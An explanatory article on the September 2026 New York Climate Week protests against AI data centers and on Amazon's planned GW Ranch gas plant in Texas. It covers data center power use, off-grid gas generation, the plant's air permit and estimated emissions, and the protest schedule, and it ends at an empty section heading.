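# The September 2026 New York Climate Week protests against AI data centers and Amazon's Texas gas plant

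## Climate Week and how AI data centers get their electricity

In September 2026, during Climate Week in New York, a coalition of climate groups rallied at the offices of AI companies. They called for a halt to new data centers, the buildings or campuses where computers run online services and train and operate AI models. They also opposed a gas power plant in Pecos County, Texas, that Amazon is backing to power an AI data center. The argument is mostly about electricity, and following it requires knowing how a data center gets its power and what a gas plant emits.

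### Climate Week NYC

Climate Week NYC has taken place every year since 2009 alongside the UN General Assembly, when heads of government and many people who want their attention are already in Manhattan. Climate Group, an international non-profit that works with companies and governments, runs the official program and invites anyone else to host an event as part of the week. The 2026 event ran from September 20 to 27. The day before it opened, Misdary (2026) reported in *NYC Climate Week opens with an invitation to ‘smash a data center'* that more than 1,000 events were planned. Climate Group later counted more than 1,500 events and more than 120,000 people in *About Climate Week NYC*.

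Climate Week's events have little in common beyond their subject. Johnson (2026), in *Climate Week 2026*, describes closed-door meetings of chief executives, speed-dating between clean-technology founders and investors, and a crowdsourced activist program called People's Climate Week. Climate Group's *Climate Week 2026* lists "Technology and AI" as one of twelve official themes. In the less official program, the advocacy group Greenwashed invited New Yorkers to start the week in Central Park by hitting a piñata shaped like a data center.

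### Why AI data centers use so much electricity

American data centers used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of all the electricity the country consumed. This is the newest official estimate, and it comes from the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research lab.

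A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy. Companies usually announce the size of data centers and power plants in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power, which is the rate at which energy is produced or used. One gigawatt is one billion watts. A plant producing 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year generates 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. By the same conversion, the country's data centers drew an average of about 22 GW in 2024.

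That 4.7% is already out of date. Smith and colleagues use a model in which consumption grows by 22% in 2025 and another 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects national demand of 4,270 TWh in 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star, so the share would now be around 7%. For 2030, the laboratory's central case is 11.8%, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

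The laboratory models these numbers from shipments of servers and chips. It estimates how much power each machine draws over a year, then adds cooling and other overhead. Direct measurement has barely begun. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys, after identifying 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) reports a much lower Harvard-led estimate of 82 TWh a year, but that study covers only 403 data centers, so it does not contradict the national total.

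AI pushes the total up because its servers contain accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel and draw far more power than ordinary processors. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average server with eight GPUs will draw more than 4 kilowatts around the clock in 2026, roughly the average use of three American homes. Companies pack these servers tightly. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

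Each generation of chips does more computing per unit of energy, and the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen steeply. Total consumption is still rising because people use AI more often and for more demanding work. Generating a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

Operators install enough servers to answer users at the busiest moments, so much of the equipment sits idle at other times. Smith and colleagues assume that these servers will run at an average of only 20% of their computing capability in 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. Both assumptions are based on limited data. Raising each to 30% adds a fifth to the laboratory's 2030 estimate, more than any other single change the team tried.

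### Connecting to the grid

Most data centers get their electricity from the public grid. The developer applies to the local utility or grid operator for a connection that can supply a set amount of power, and engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants can serve the new load. If they can't, somebody has to build substations, transmission lines or generators first. Each applicant waits behind earlier ones in a line called the interconnection queue.

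A data center takes one to two years to complete, according to the IEA, but a grid upgrade often takes much longer. In Texas, requests from large users have passed 56 GW and transmission projects take five to seven years, according to an analysis from the University of Houston's law center. The Arizona Daily Star also mentions a pause in connecting new data center projects to the Texas grid. Real demand is probably lower than the requests suggest, because some projects will never go ahead. Smith and colleagues also cite a rough estimate that data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they request.

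Data centers have become a political issue in large part because customers share the costs of the grid. Utilities generally pay for new infrastructure up front and recover the money through their rates. Senator Warren's office (2026), which is pressing for more disclosure from data centers, objects that this raises prices for every customer in the region. That can happen, but on a system with spare capacity, a large, steady customer can bring prices down by spreading fixed costs over more sales, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* points out. Where capacity is tight, the same customer may force new investment, and regulators decide who pays for it.

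A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, lets the grid operator order large users to cut their consumption or run their own generators in an emergency. A draft rule published in March 2026 would make large users pay for their connections and post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. The University of Houston analysis argues that these protections for other customers also gave developers another reason to leave the grid. A campus with no grid connection avoids the fees, the emergency orders and the years of studies.

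### Generating power on site

The alternative is on-site, or "behind-the-meter," generation, in which the developer builds a power plant at the data center. Some developers use it only until they can connect to the grid. The largest data center to have relied mainly on its own power so far, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines and scaled them down once a 150-megawatt grid connection came online. Other developers plan to stay off the grid permanently.

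The number of such plans has grown quickly. Nearly 60 US data centers have plans for their own gas plants, according to research by the analytics firm Cleanview cited in The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). GW Ranch, the Pecos County site that Amazon has acquired, is one such project. Worldwide, the IEA counts over 100 GW of planned on-site gas capacity for data centers, most of it in the US, but expects only 15 to 27 GW to be installed by 2030. In February 2026, its analysts checked satellite images of projects totaling 50 GW and found that construction had not started on three-quarters of that capacity.

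Gas is the usual choice for practical reasons. A gas plant can run at any hour, whereas solar and wind output depends on the weather and needs storage. Gas turbines and engines start quickly and produce a lot of power in a small area, and a developer can install them one unit at a time. The fuel is cheap in the United States, at around $4 per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat), against about $12 in Europe in 2025. Several technology companies have signed up for new small nuclear reactors, but these are not expected to start running until around 2030. Gas plants can also get permits quickly. According to the University of Houston analysis, a 519-megawatt gas plant in Texas reportedly got its air permit three weeks after the application.

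Reliability is harder to achieve without the grid. Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, because it breaks down and needs maintenance. On the grid, hundreds of other plants make up for one that stops. An isolated campus needs its own spares, and the IEA calculates that serving a 1 GW data center takes roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more. Press reports can therefore give very different sizes for the same project, depending on whether they cite its nameplate capacity, which is the most that all its generators could produce together, or its delivered output, which is the power it can supply steadily after allowing for spare units and losses.

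Spare turbines don't help if the single pipeline that feeds them all fails, so some sites need a second fuel stored on the premises. Turbines also respond too slowly to follow sudden changes in the power demand of AI computing, so batteries have to cover the difference. In one documented case, the demand of a block of training servers rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical aeroderivative turbine, which is adapted from an aircraft engine, needs about five minutes to start and reach full output.

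All this makes on-site power expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour with turbines at the less reliable end of the range, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Developers pay more in the hope of getting power sooner, but waits for new gas turbines have stretched to five years or more, and the agency doubts that a developer starting now would necessarily get power sooner than by waiting for the grid. Developers who already have turbines on order are better placed.

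### What a gas plant emits

Natural gas is mostly methane, a molecule of one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms. When it burns, the carbon combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, and the hydrogen forms water. Burning enough gas to release one million Btu of heat produces about 117 pounds (53 kilograms) of carbon dioxide in any machine, but plants differ in how much gas they need for each megawatt-hour of electricity. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in a technical document on turbines (EPA, 2024) that higher efficiency reduces the fuel burned and, correspondingly, the carbon dioxide emitted.

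A simple-cycle plant works much like a jet engine. Burning gas spins a turbine, which drives a generator, and the hot exhaust goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine and produces more electricity from the same gas. According to the EIA's averages for 2024, simple-cycle turbines burned 10,999 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour and combined-cycle plants burned 7,548, so simple-cycle turbines needed 46% more fuel for the same electricity. The table converts these averages to emissions using the 117-pound factor. It includes reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines and are also popular for on-site power.

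| Type of gas plant | Gas burned per megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide from 1 GW running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cycle | 11.0 million Btu | 1,290 pounds (0.58 metric tons) | 5.1 million metric tons |
| Reciprocating engine | 8.9 million Btu | 1,040 pounds (0.47 metric tons) | 4.1 million metric tons |
| Combined cycle | 7.5 million Btu | 880 pounds (0.40 metric tons) | 3.5 million metric tons |

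These averages include many old machines, so a new plant should do better. The IEA assumes 40% efficiency for on-site turbines, which works out to about 1,000 pounds per megawatt-hour. Combined-cycle plants already meet a limit of 832 pounds, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *CO2 from gas turbines is the same as CO2 from coal plants*, so newer equipment narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

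The university textbook *Natural Gas Generators* notes that developers still choose simple-cycle turbines and engines because the steam equipment makes a plant more complex and costly. Small units also suit an isolated campus, where losing one large machine would cut off much of the power supply. The pressures that lead data centers off the grid therefore also tend to lead them to less efficient gas plants.

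Besides emitting carbon dioxide from its smokestack, a gas power plant contributes to warming through methane that leaks from the wells, pipelines and processing equipment that supply it. The UN's climate science panel estimates that a ton of methane from fossil fuels causes about 30 times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide over a century, and more than 80 times as much over 20 years. The ratio is lower over a century because methane breaks down faster in the air.

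Even small leaks can therefore add substantially to the warming caused by burning gas. Burning 100 tons of methane produces 275 tons of carbon dioxide. If one more ton leaks along the way, it adds the equivalent of about 30 tons of carbon dioxide over a century, or 11%, and of more than 80 tons over 20 years, or about 30%. Leak rates vary a lot between gas fields and are hard to measure. A power plant's air permit doesn't cover leaks from the wells and pipelines that supply it, only what the plant itself releases.

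## The gas plant Amazon is backing in Texas

GW Ranch covers more than 8,000 acres of Pecos County, in West Texas, about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton. Amazon plans to build a campus of AI data centers there and power it with a gas plant on the same land, with no connection to the Texas grid at first. At full size the plant could produce up to 7.65 GW, more than any gas plant now operating in the United States, according to CTV News. Its air permit allows up to 33 million short tons (about 30 million metric tons) of greenhouse gases a year, nearly all of it carbon dioxide. Actual emissions will depend on how many turbines the plant has and how hard they run.

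### From permit application to construction site

Pacifico Energy, a developer based in San Juan Capistrano, California, began work on GW Ranch in early 2024. On August 4, 2025, it applied for an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). Pacifico Energy announced the project that month without naming a customer, and promised 1 GW of power in 2028 and 5 GW in 2030.

TCEQ published a preliminary approval on December 4 and issued the permit on January 21, 2026, less than six months after the application. Pacifico had chosen an expedited track, in which applicants pay surcharges that fund overtime and contract reviewers, according to the University of Houston analysis. After receiving the permit, Pacifico moved its date for first power up to the first half of 2027. It also said it had secured its turbines, which would spare it the long wait for new ones.

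Amazon's involvement became public only in August. Pecos County had already approved a tax abatement for the power plant in June, according to Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a trade database of data centers. A satellite image from July 24 showed crews clearing land. On August 4, Amazon filed plans for three data center buildings with the state. These filings are registrations with a program that checks whether new buildings are accessible to people with disabilities, though most reports call them construction permits. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for Building A lists Amazon Data Services as the owner, a floor area of 189,060 square feet, and an estimated cost of $300 million.

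Michael Thomas, founder of the analytics firm Cleanview, connected Amazon to the plant. His team searched satellite images for Amazon's new project and found fresh clearing at the location in Pacifico's permit records. On August 7, Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Amazon had confirmed acquiring the site and planned to buy the plant's power.

Amazon's filings for the first buildings give a completion date of December 1, 2026, four months after the start of work. That date looks like a placeholder, since a data center normally takes a year or two to build. Cleanview's *AWS GW Ranch* lists the second building as opening in 2027 and the tenth in 2030, at 75 megawatts each, plus an undated expansion of 4,000 megawatts. Ten such buildings and the expansion would need 4,750 megawatts, close to the 5,000 that Pacifico originally promised.

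As of late 2026, the plant had yet to produce any power. Baxtel lists the campus as under construction, with an opening in 2027 and expansions through 2031. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide, still lists the power plant itself as in "pre-construction" on its page *GW Ranch Energy Center*. The two entries may have been updated at different times, but both can be correct, because crews can clear land and start on data halls before installing turbines. The plant already had its air permit when Texas paused environmental permits for data centers, a pause that ended in November, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026).

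The later phases are much less certain than the first. In January, Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘Largest Power Project’* quoted Gabriel Collins, an energy researcher at Rice University, as saying that not every giant project announced in Texas would go ahead. Those that did would add perhaps 100 megawatts at a time over several years and might never reach full capacity. He said this before Amazon was known to be the customer. Having a buyer with Amazon's money removes one common reason such projects fail, but Amazon may not want all 5 GW.

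### What Amazon owns and what Pacifico sells

Amazon owns the land and will own the data centers. Pacifico is still developing the power plant and will sell the electricity to Amazon, according to Baxtel. Pacifico GW LLC holds the air permit. Global Energy Monitor lists the company as the plant's sole owner and a wholly owned subsidiary of Pacifico Energy Group.

Some reports suggest a closer financial tie between Amazon and the plant. A New York Times article, republished as Oman Observer's *New Amazon data center stokes worry in the US* (2026), describes Amazon as "investing in" the plant, and CTV News uses "financially backing." Either phrase could refer to the power purchase alone. Lenders are far more willing to finance a power plant when a creditworthy customer has agreed to buy its output, so a purchase agreement is a form of backing even if Amazon does not own the plant. Amazon did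 not disclose what it paid for the site, and it is unclear whether the company is also putting money directly into the plant.

Pacifico must keep the plant's pollution within its permit limits. Amazon decides how many data centers to build, and therefore how much electricity Pacifico can sell, because the site has no other outlet for its power. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* describes a plant that will not be connected to the public grid or able to sell power to it.

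Amazon says it has designed the campus to move to grid power "as interconnection timelines allow." In its public statement, Amazon set no date for the move and made no commitment about how much the turbines would run afterwards. They could become backup generators, or they could remain the main supply with the grid in reserve, which would produce far more emissions.

This project is much larger than anything Pacifico has done before. The company says it has developed, owned or operated about 1,750 megawatts of generation since 2009, less than a quarter of the gas capacity in this one permit. In September 2026 it also met officials in neighboring Brewster County about a similar project northwest of Alpine, according to *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials* (Cantrell, 2026).

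Pacifico has met opposition in Hood County, near Dallas, where it proposed a data center and a 456-megawatt power project called Fort Spunky on more than 560 acres. The local water utility's board voted unanimously in February 2026 to refuse it water, and the county's commissioners then rejected the concept plan by three votes to two, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* (2026). Pecos County has been much more welcoming. The judge who heads its government and its economic development director both endorsed GW Ranch in Pacifico's first announcement. The judge spoke of the county's growth, and the director expected a larger tax base and new jobs with little strain on local water or infrastructure.

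### The turbines

The permit covers 35 gas turbines. Global Energy Monitor lists 1,312.5 megawatts of Siemens SGT-800 turbines and 6,342 megawatts of a model it doesn't name. Siemens rates the largest version of the SGT-800 at 62.5 megawatts, which would mean 21 of them. The other 14 turbines would then be 453 megawatts each, close to the size of the largest gas turbines made.

The 35 turbines have a combined nameplate capacity of 7.65 GW. The permit also describes a nominal delivered output of 5 GW, which Thomas added to his article as a clarification after publication. Pacifico therefore plans about 1.5 GW of turbines for every gigawatt it expects to supply, in the middle of the IEA's range of 1.3 to 1.7 GW for an isolated data center.

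Most of that margin is probably for reliability. Pacifico promised "N+2" redundancy in its first announcement, which means two more units than the load requires, so that one can be down for maintenance when another breaks. If the two spares were 453-megawatt machines, they would account for about 0.9 GW of the 2.65 GW gap. The rest may cover further maintenance, the plant's own electricity use and the output that turbines lose in the West Texas heat.

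Global Energy Monitor classes both groups of turbines as "gas turbine," its label for simple-cycle machines, rather than combined cycle. If that is correct, the plant would burn more gas per megawatt-hour than a typical new utility plant. Pacifico calls the turbines "high-efficiency," and large modern ones are efficient by simple-cycle standards.

Pacifico plans several gas lines to supply the plant. One, a 15-mile direct pipeline to Waha, the main gas trading hub of West Texas, would have a capacity of 1 billion cubic feet a day. Pacifico also plans batteries and some solar panels, but Amazon has said only that it is "exploring" both.

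### What the air permit covers

GW Ranch needed its permit under a federal program for large new sources of pollution in places where the air already meets national standards. Texas runs the program within its borders. The applicant has to show that the plant will use the best available control technology and that its emissions won't push local air past legal limits.

For certain pollutants, the limits include an "increment", the most that new sources in an area may together add to the concentration in the air. TCEQ's *Aviso de Solicitud y Decisión Preliminar*, the Spanish version of its December 2025 notice, gives estimates for GW Ranch. Fine soot (particles no more than 2.5 micrometers across) comes closest to its increment. On the worst days, GW Ranch and other new sources nearby would add as much as 6.2 micrograms per cubic meter, out of an allowed 9. Averaged over a year, they would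 add 0.9 out of an allowed 4. For nitrogen dioxide, they would add 1.7 out of an allowed 25.

TCEQ's executive director concluded that the plant would not break any state or federal air quality rule or significantly harm soils, vegetation or visibility. That finding is about local air. Carbon dioxide has no increment (a limit on how much a pollutant's local concentration may rise), because the United States has no national standard for its concentration in the air and a ton has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. For greenhouse gases, TCEQ therefore reviews only whether the applicant has chosen acceptable technology. It caps the plant's total emissions of these gases but doesn't assess whether that total is too large.

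Texas has no general siting review for power plants and no state law requiring an environmental impact study, according to the University of Houston analysis. TCEQ has no authority over noise and little over groundwater pumping. For a private plant with no grid connection, the air permit is in practice the main state approval. Texas has no obvious forum for questions that other states would spread over several proceedings, such as whether a remote ranch is a sensible place for one of the country's largest power plants.

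Opponents can ask for a contested case hearing, which resembles a civil trial. To get one, they must explain how the emissions would affect them differently from the general public, and state where their property is and how they use it. Climate damage doesn't fit this requirement well because it affects everyone. Under a 2015 Texas law, the draft permit counts as initial evidence that the applicant has met the legal requirements, so opponents must produce evidence to rebut it.

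Even people who live near a plant often fail to get a hearing. In February 2026, TCEQ's commissioners refused hearings to ranchers and the Sierra Club over Project Matador, another huge gas and data center project outside Amarillo. The agency's own public interest counsel had recommended granting them.

### Local pollution and water

A plant this large emits thousands of tons of local pollutants, even though gas burns more cleanly than coal. The table lists the yearly maximums that Pacifico proposed in its application.

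| Pollutant | Proposed maximum, short tons a year |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 5,955 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2,830 |
| Ammonia | 1,925 |
| Particulate matter (soot) | 999 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 838 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 398 |
| Hazardous air pollutants, combined | 160 |
| Sulfuric acid | 61 |

TCEQ warns that the emissions figures in an application can change during the review. The final figures seem similar, since Inside Climate News found more than 12,000 tons a year of regulated pollutants in the permit documents, and the main categories in the application add up to about 13,000.

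Almost all the soot would be the finest kind, which penetrates deep into the lungs and contributes to heart and lung disease. Nitrogen oxides aggravate respiratory illness and help form smog. Pacifico plans to reduce them with selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, turning most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Some of the ammonia escapes unreacted, which is why a gas plant emits so much of it. A second catalyst would burn off carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds.

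Hazardous air pollutants are substances such as formaldehyde and benzene that can cause cancer or other serious illness. Federal law treats a plant as a major source if it can emit 10 tons a year of any one of them. The highest figure for a single pollutant in Pacifico's application is 67 tons a year.

These quantities are large, but the plant would emit them in a sparsely populated area, and the predicted concentrations are within the legal increments, which are allowances for added pollution. The permit documents therefore don't suggest a local emergency. The plant could still harm people nearby, because fine soot can be harmful below the legal limits.

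Water is the other local concern, since the county is dry. Pacifico said in 2025 that the project would need "no external water sources." Amazon now plans to use brackish groundwater, which is too salty for drinking or irrigation, and cooling technology that limits how much it needs. It will also look into using produced water, the salty and often contaminated water that comes up with oil and gas. Amazon has not said how much water the campus will use. The power plant's simple-cycle turbines need little cooling water because there is no steam to condense.

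### How much carbon dioxide the plant would emit

The permit ceiling of 33 million short tons is about 29.9 million metric tons. The total includes other greenhouse gases, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, but the amounts are small enough to treat it all as carbon dioxide here.

Dividing the emissions ceiling by a year's electricity helps show what the ceiling represents. If the plant delivered 5 GW all year, it would generate 43.8 TWh, and emitting 29.9 million metric tons would mean 0.68 metric tons per megawatt-hour. That rate is implausibly high. The average American simple-cycle turbine, including many old ones, emits about 0.58 metric tons per megawatt-hour, and to reach 0.68 the plant would have to convert only about 27% of the energy in its gas into electricity.

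If all 35 turbines ran at their full 7.65 GW all year, they would generate 67 TWh, and the same ceiling would equal 0.45 metric tons per megawatt-hour. This matches the rate for a turbine with 40% efficiency, the IEA's assumption for on-site plants. The ceiling therefore appears to be the emissions from running every turbine, including spares, at full power all year, which would generate more power than the 5 GW the campus needs.

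Collins calculated that the plant would use 1 to 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day at 7.65 GW. Burning 1 billion cubic feet a day for a year releases about 20 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, so the plant would release 20 to 40 million metric tons a year by his estimate. The permit ceiling is in the middle of that range. Pacifico's direct pipeline to Waha could carry 1 billion cubic feet a day, roughly enough gas for 5 GW of steady output.

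This plant's rate is probably between 0.45 and 0.58 metric tons per megawatt-hour. New turbines should be near the bottom of that range at full load, but they burn more gas per megawatt-hour at part load. An isolated plant has to run some of its machines below full output so that they can take over if another fails. A middle value of 0.5 allows for some of the extra gas this burns. The table applies these rates to three levels of average output.

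| Average output over the year | Electricity | Million metric tons of carbon dioxide at 0.45 | At 0.50 | At 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.5 GW | 21.9 TWh | 9.9 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 19.7 | 21.9 | 25.4 |

A first phase supplying 1 GW would thus emit around 4.4 million metric tons a year, and a plant supplying 5 GW would emit around 22 million, about a quarter below the ceiling. The first phase could emit less, because in January 2026 Pacifico gave 1 GW as its gross capacity. If that includes the same share of spare turbines as the whole plant, steady output would be nearer 0.65 GW and emissions about 2.9 million metric tons a year.

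Most of the potential emissions would come from phases that nobody has built yet. The campaign group Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon makes this point in *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, and the arithmetic supports it, since 1 GW is only a fifth of the planned delivered output.

These figures exclude methane that leaks before the gas reaches the turbines. If one ton leaked for every 100 tons burned, the leaks would add the equivalent of about 2.4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to the 5 GW case, based on methane's warming effect over a century, or more than 6 million based on its effect over 20 years.

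### Whether it would be the country's largest source

Many reports describe GW Ranch as potentially the largest single source of greenhouse gases in the United States. They usually compare the 33 million tons a year its permit allows with the actual emissions of the James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, currently the country's most polluting power plant. Miller emits about 16 million tons a year, according to the New York Times article, or about half of GW Ranch's limit. Thomas and the Times both note that plants rarely emit as much as their permits allow.

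A fairer test is how much electricity GW Ranch would have to generate to emit more than Miller. Miller's 16 million short tons equal 14.5 million metric tons. At 0.5 metric tons per megawatt-hour, GW Ranch would emit that much by generating 29 TWh a year, an average output of about 3.3 GW. The average would be 3.7 GW with cleaner turbines that emit 0.45 metric tons per megawatt-hour, and 2.9 GW at a rate of 0.58.

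Miller's own emissions are somewhat uncertain. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, cites federal data showing more than 20 million tons in 2024. If those are also short tons, GW Ranch would need to generate an average of about 4.1 GW to emit more than Miller.

At 1 GW, the first phase would emit less than a third as much as Miller, even on the lower figure. A campus drawing a steady 5 GW would emit more than Miller on either figure, even with turbines at the clean end of the range. Between those two cases, the result depends on how fully Amazon uses what Pacifico builds. Smith and colleagues cite a rough estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request. If the same held here, a fully built GW Ranch would average 2.5 GW and emit about 11 million metric tons, less than Miller. Half is probably too low, because Amazon would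 be paying for a dedicated power plant and so has more reason to size this campus carefully. But the claim would be true only if the campus were almost fully built and heavily used, which could not happen until around 2030 on the current schedule.

GW Ranch might not be the largest new source by then either. A public-private partnership involving the Japanese investment company SoftBank plans to build a 9.2 GW gas plant in Ohio, according to CTV News. It would supply both a data center and the public grid. If the plant is built at that size, uses similar turbines and runs at the same share of its capacity as GW Ranch, it would emit more than GW Ranch.

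## The protests in New York, 19 to 24 September 2026

Amazon's role at GW Ranch had been public for six weeks when Climate Week began, and the plant was an obvious target for opponents of data centers. A coalition of 26 groups sponsored a week of action called "Unplug AI," with protests planned outside the New York offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google and at a gas plant in Brooklyn. A reporter from Brooklyn College's news service covered the Brooklyn protest in person, but the rallies outside OpenAI and Amazon seem to have received no news coverage.

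### The coalition and its schedule

The organizers wrote on a sign-up page, *Unplug AI Week of Action*, that they wanted the public to see big technology companies as "a climate villain." They also hoped to slow the building of AI data centers and reduce the industry's political and economic power.

The sponsors included large national organizations such as Greenpeace USA, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against fracking, as well as Stand.earth, the environmental group behind Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon. Local sponsors included Sunrise NYC, Climate Families NYC and Rise and Resist. Nine of the 26 sponsors have "Third Act" or "350" in their names. Third Act organizes Americans over 60, and 350 is a network of climate groups. The writer Bill McKibben, one of the week's main speakers, founded both Third Act and 350.org, so the coalition was less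 varied than its long sponsor list suggests.

The table gives the schedule as the organizers announced it.

| Date | Planned event | Time and place |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, September 19 | Making signs and banners | Noon, Many Hands art space |
| Sunday, September 20 | Training in confronting officials and executives | 3 p.m., Many Hands art space |
| Monday, September 21 | Rally at OpenAI | 5 p.m., 295 Lafayette Street, Manhattan |
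| Tuesday, September 22 | Press conference and rally at Amazon Web Services | 11:30 a.m., 12 West 39th Street, Manhattan |
| Wednesday, September 23 | Family protest at Google | 4:30 p.m., 111 Eighth Avenue, Manhattan |
| Thursday, September 24 | Protest at the Gowanus gas plant | 6 p.m., 29th Street and Second Avenue, Brooklyn |

Sunday's training taught "birddogging," which means approaching powerful people at public appearances and pressing them to answer for their decisions, often on camera. It is unclear how many people attended or whether any of them confronted anyone later that week.

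Other events were planned that day. Greenwashed scheduled its data center piñata for 11 a.m. in Central Park and would tell only those who registered the exact location, according to Misdary. It is unclear whether the event went ahead. New Yorkers on social media had been joking about paving over all 843 acres of the park to build one large data center. GW Ranch is more than nine times that size. At 2:30 p.m., the protest group Climate Defiance and the environmental wing of the Democratic Socialists of America were due to hold "Take Back Our Power," according to Hill Heat's events calendar, *Climate Desk Live* (2026).

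### OpenAI, Amazon and Google

The organizers objected to OpenAI partly for political reasons. In their invitation to Monday's rally, they said that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI executive, had given $25 million to President Trump's super PAC, and they urged elected officials to regulate AI and pass moratoriums on data centers. No news report of the rally seems to exist, and there is no reliable figure for turnout. The rally probably took place, because the same organizers held Thursday's protest at the place they had announced.

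Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, defended the company's climate commitments that Monday at an event in New York run by the news site Axios.

Tuesday's press conference and rally focused on GW Ranch. It was held at a building used by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that runs Amazon's data centers. The organizers advertised speeches by McKibben, former technology worker Holly Alpine, Kavita Sthanumurthy of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, and people fighting data centers where they live. This rally also seems to have gone unreported, so there is no independent record of what the speakers said or how many people heard them.

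McKibben and Sthanumurthy reached a wider audience that day through Democracy Now!, a left-leaning news program that airs live at 8 a.m., more than three hours before the rally. In Democracy Now!'s *Climate Activists Target AI Data Centers* (2026), Sthanumurthy said that fossil fuels were powering much of the AI boom even though companies such as Amazon claimed to use 100% renewable energy. She said her group's research had put the figure nearer 22%. McKibben said it was too late to prevent the climate crisis but that solar and wind power were now cheap enough "to blunt its worst excesses."

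Sthanumurthy is almost certainly a former Amazon employee. Democracy Now!, which had just interviewed her, described her as a former Amazon software engineer and a member of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. The organizers billed her less specifically as an "Amazon Employees for Climate Justice worker," which gives the impression that she still works for Amazon but only connects her to the group.

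Amazon Employees for Climate Justice has support inside the company. According to the group's *AI Open Letter*, more than 1,000 employees and more than 4,000 outside supporters have signed the letter, which demands that chief executive Andy Jassy and his senior team roll out AI more responsibly. The group also organized a large walkout in 2019, the day after Amazon announced the Climate Pledge, its commitment to net-zero carbon emissions by 2040.

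McKibben (2026) recalled that walkout in *Amazon Crime*, a newsletter published a week after the planned rally. He accused Amazon of adding "19th century smoking chimneys" to its facilities to get more computing power. He also suggested that Climate Pledge Arena, the Seattle hockey rink whose naming rights Amazon bought in 2020, be renamed "AI Avarice Arena."

McKibben also responded to remarks Hurst made that week at an event held by the news site Semafor, where she said that Amazon was revising some of its practices and wanted communities to hold it accountable. McKibben took this to mean that Amazon would offer towns more money to accept data centers, which would not reduce emissions. His point about emissions is sound, but the remarks he quotes are about transparency and accountability and don't mention payments.

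The organizers planned a Wednesday protest for families outside Google's offices in Chelsea. They called for moratoriums on using AI in schools and on building data centers, and presented both as ways to protect children's futures. It is unclear how many families came.

### The panel that Climate Defiance stopped

The most disruptive protest of the week came on Wednesday, when Climate Defiance interrupted a panel discussion about responsible AI. The group posted a video on social media and said it had "halted Amazon's panel" and that "every guest and every speaker had to leave the premises." The protest was not on the Unplug AI schedule, and Climate Defiance was not among the week's 26 sponsors.

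The panel's organizer was Okta, not Amazon, as Frederick (2026) pointed out in *Designed to Withstand*. Okta sells software for managing logins and digital identities. AWS and the software company Salesforce were taking part, and Climate Week NYC's website listed the event. Frederick accepted that the protesters had disrupted the panel, but the detail about everyone having to leave comes from Climate Defiance itself.

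Frederick had some sympathy with the protesters and thought Amazon's public statement about the Pecos County campus could well irritate them. But he objected that the protest drew attention away from other dangers of AI, including that it could wipe out humanity. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the UN Security Council that week that people could lose control of AI or that it could threaten humanity as a whole. Frederick's objection did not address the protesters' claims about emissions.

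Critics of data centers were also among the week's invited speakers. On Thursday morning, Mayor Zohran Mamdani was due to open a public discussion at The New School, a university in Manhattan. Hill Heat lists the first panel as "AI's Hidden Toll," with the head of an environmental justice group from Memphis, the president of the Natural Resources Defense Council and the mayor of Phoenix. McKibben was scheduled for a later panel with the mayor of Boston.

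### The protest at the Gowanus gas plant

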